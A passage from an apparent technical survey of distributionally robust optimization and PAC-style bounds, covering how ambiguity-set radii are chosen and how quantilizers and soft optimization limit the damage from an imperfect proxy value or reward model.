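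*The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie--Read Divergences* (2026) gives the corresponding result for classifiers, which is that the classifier with the fewest errors on the sample also solves the robust problem on that sample.

Estimating the worst case can also take more data than estimating the ordinary rate. The Cressie–Read divergences have a parameter k, with χ² at k = 2 and KL as the limit when k falls to 1. With m samples, the error in the estimated worst case shrinks as 1/√m for k above 2, but only as 1/∛m at k = 1.5, where a hundred times more data reduces the error to about a fifth. Convergence is even slower for a KL ball when failures are rare. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure probability is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, and the worst case within 0.082 nats of a distribution with a 0.3% failure rate is 4.5%. After 100,000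 trials without a failure, the bound on the ordinary rate drops to 0.003%, but the worst case drops only to 1.6%.

Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, object that the penalty for shift in the earlier work is the same for every controller. The objection is effectively right for collisions, but it is slightly too strong in general, because the exponential average depends on the spread of costs when they can take values between 0 and 1.

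One approach replaces the KL ball with a Wasserstein ball of radius w around the training distribution of disturbances. Within this ball, a controller's expected loss rises by at most w times its steepness, the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the disturbance. A PAC-Bayes term is then added to account for the finite sample. Suppose controller A has a training loss of 1.0 and a steepness of 5, and controller B has a training loss of 1.2 and a steepness of 1. At w = 0.1 their robust losses are 1.5 and 1.3, so B ranks ahead of A even though its training loss is higher. If the loss has a standard deviation of 1 and the divergence over controllers is 10 nats, then at δ = 0.05 the sampling term falls from 0.20 with 1,000 disturbances to 0.02 with 100,000, while the steepness term stays the same.

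A KL penalty on actions would be a poor substitute for that charge if the usual controller is the steep one.

### Radii that come from a sample

Another way to join the two theories is to choose the radius of the ball statistically. Many researchers build the ambiguity set as a confidence region, which contains the true distribution with, say, 95% probability. The worst-case expected loss over the set is then an upper confidence bound on the true expected loss.

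Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, derive a KL ball without requiring a confidence region. They define disappointment as the event that a decision's true expected cost exceeds the predicted cost. They then look for the prediction method that overestimates costs the least, among all those whose probability of disappointment falls at least as fast as exp(−mε). With finitely many outcomes, the unique solution is the worst-case expected cost over every Q with KL(P‖Q) ≤ ε, where P is the empirical distribution. The derivation uses large deviations theory, and their problem has no adversary.

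The radius is therefore a rate. Holding it fixed means demanding that disappointment become exponentially rarer as data accumulate, and the prediction stays pessimistic forever. Holding the probability fixed at δ instead means setting ε to about log(1/δ)/m. By Van Parys and colleagues' result, the added pessimism is proportional to √ε times the standard deviation of the cost in the sample. With the constant from the small-radius formula and the largest possible standard deviation for a cost between 0 and 1, it comes to

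$$\tfrac12\sqrt{2\varepsilon}=\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

which is exactly Hoeffding's margin for a predictor fixed in advance. For sampling error, the robust and the statistical accounts recommend the same amount of caution, and the robust one recommends less when costs vary little. (This ball has its arguments in the opposite order from the one behind exponential tilting, but for small radii the two give nearly the same worst case.)

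The exponential rate is reliable only for large samples. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021) show in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information* that the probability of disappointment is at most (m + 1)^k exp(−mε) for every sample size m, where k is the number of outcomes and ε is the radius. With three outcomes and a radius of 0.01, this method-of-types bound exceeds 1 at 1,000 observations, so it is useless there, but it falls to 0.3% at 3,000 and about two in a hundred billion at 5,000.

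The radius for a learned model can also come from the model's own generalization bound. *Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control* (2026) starts from a bound on a predictor's excess cross-entropy, the amount by which its average −log probability of what happens exceeds the lowest achievable. If the model class contains the truth, that excess is the average KL divergence of the true distribution from the predicted one, so bounding it defines a KL ball around the prediction, this time in the order that leads to exponential tilting. But the bound applies to an average over situations. An average of 0.01 nats is consistent with a divergence of 1 nat in one situation out of a hundred, and a planner that needs a set for its current situation has to allow for that.

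These radii all shrink to zero, which is right only if the data come from the right source and the model can represent it. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* uses a posterior over parameters to account for limited data and a ball around each model to account for the possibility that the whole family is wrong. The formula for the radius in *Distributionally Robust Optimisation with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets* separates these two effects explicitly. Suppose the model is normal with a known standard deviation, the true distribution is normal with a standard deviation 1.5 times as large, and the prior is flat. The required radius averages 0.30 nats with 20 observations and 0.22 with 2,000. The wrong standard deviation contributes 0.22 nats at both sample sizes, while the small sample contributes about 0.08 nats with 20 observations and almost nothing with 2,000.

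Sutter and colleagues consider shifts that are partly understood, and call the problem hopeless when the shift is arbitrary and unknown. Suppose 80% of the patients in a study are older men, and a disease affects 30% of them and 10% of the other patients, so the rate in the study is 26%. If older men make up half of the population to be served, the method first finds the distribution with that share of older men that is closest to the sample in KL divergence. This distribution is an exponential tilt of the sample, which here just reweights the two groups, and it gives a disease rate of 20%. The method then places a ball around the reweighted sample to account for sampling error, and the ball's radius can shrink as more patients join the study.

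The tilted distribution in this example is 0.22 nats from the sample. Someone who knew only that distance and put a KL ball of that radius around the sample would have to plan for disease rates as high as 58%.

Sutter and colleagues also apply the method to estimating the cost of a new policy from records of an old one. This shift is self-induced, and the agent knows its direction exactly because it knows both policies. However, it lacks data on the costs of actions that were rare under the old policy.

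### A bound on ordinary policies, then the worst case

Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* combines the robustness and generalization defences most directly, because it uses a generalization bound to define the set of value functions that the agent guards against. The agent has a probability distribution over the true value of each policy, and a bound on how well that distribution predicts true values, averaged over ordinary policies. Gillen considers every value function consistent with the bound and picks the distribution over policies whose worst-case value is highest.

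He starts with the quantilizer, an agent that samples at random from the top share q of ordinary policies, ranked by proxy value. It makes no policy more than 1/q times as likely as before, so it can multiply the average of any non-negative error by at most 1/q. Jessica Taylor had proved that if the bound is on the average distance between the proxy and the true value, a quantilizer is always the best response.

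To illustrate Taylor's version, suppose proxy values are normally distributed across ordinary policies with a standard deviation of 1, and differ from the true values by at most 0.01 on average. A smaller q raises both the proxy value and the possible error, 0.01/q. The best guarantee comes from q = 2.6%, which is 3.6 nats from the ordinary distribution. If the bound falls to 0.001, as it might with a hundred times more data, the best q is 0.33%, or 5.7 nats. The agent optimizes harder because it has evidence that its proxy is better, and nobody has to choose q by hand.

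Under Gillen's bound, which uses log densities instead of distances, the best policy can also drop the highest-rated policies where the estimates are too noisy. A commenter argued that the best policy always keeps a subset of the ordinary policies and scales them all up by the same factor, and Gillen agreed that this explained his toy results. Exponential tilting, by contrast, scales each action by a different amount.

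If an agent knows only that its average error under π0 is at most 0.01, an action with a probability of one in ten billion under π0 could be overrated by a hundred million. A policy that takes this action 1% of the time is only 0.17 nats from π0, but its average error could be a million. A cap on π/π0 turns a bound on the average error into a useful guarantee, but no limit on KL divergence does. Similarly, a bound on the mean squared error supports a χ² penalty, while the KL penalty needs a bound on the exponential moment of the error under π0. The usual generalization bound for a reward model concerns its average loss on held-out data, so it is not enough to justify the KL penalty in particular.

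Gillen's toy examples use an invented bound, more than ten times the actual loss. He based that ratio on a published guarantee of about 16% for a digit classifier whose true error was around 1.8%. He also concedes that the bound gives little information about situations that had zero probability in training, where the agent has to rely on prior beliefs about how similar they are to familiar ones. He lists as one of the main unsolved problems that training data include only outcomes people can evaluate. If the labels behind the bound come from raters who prefer pushy letters, the bound can be tight and the quantilizer will still pick pushy letters.
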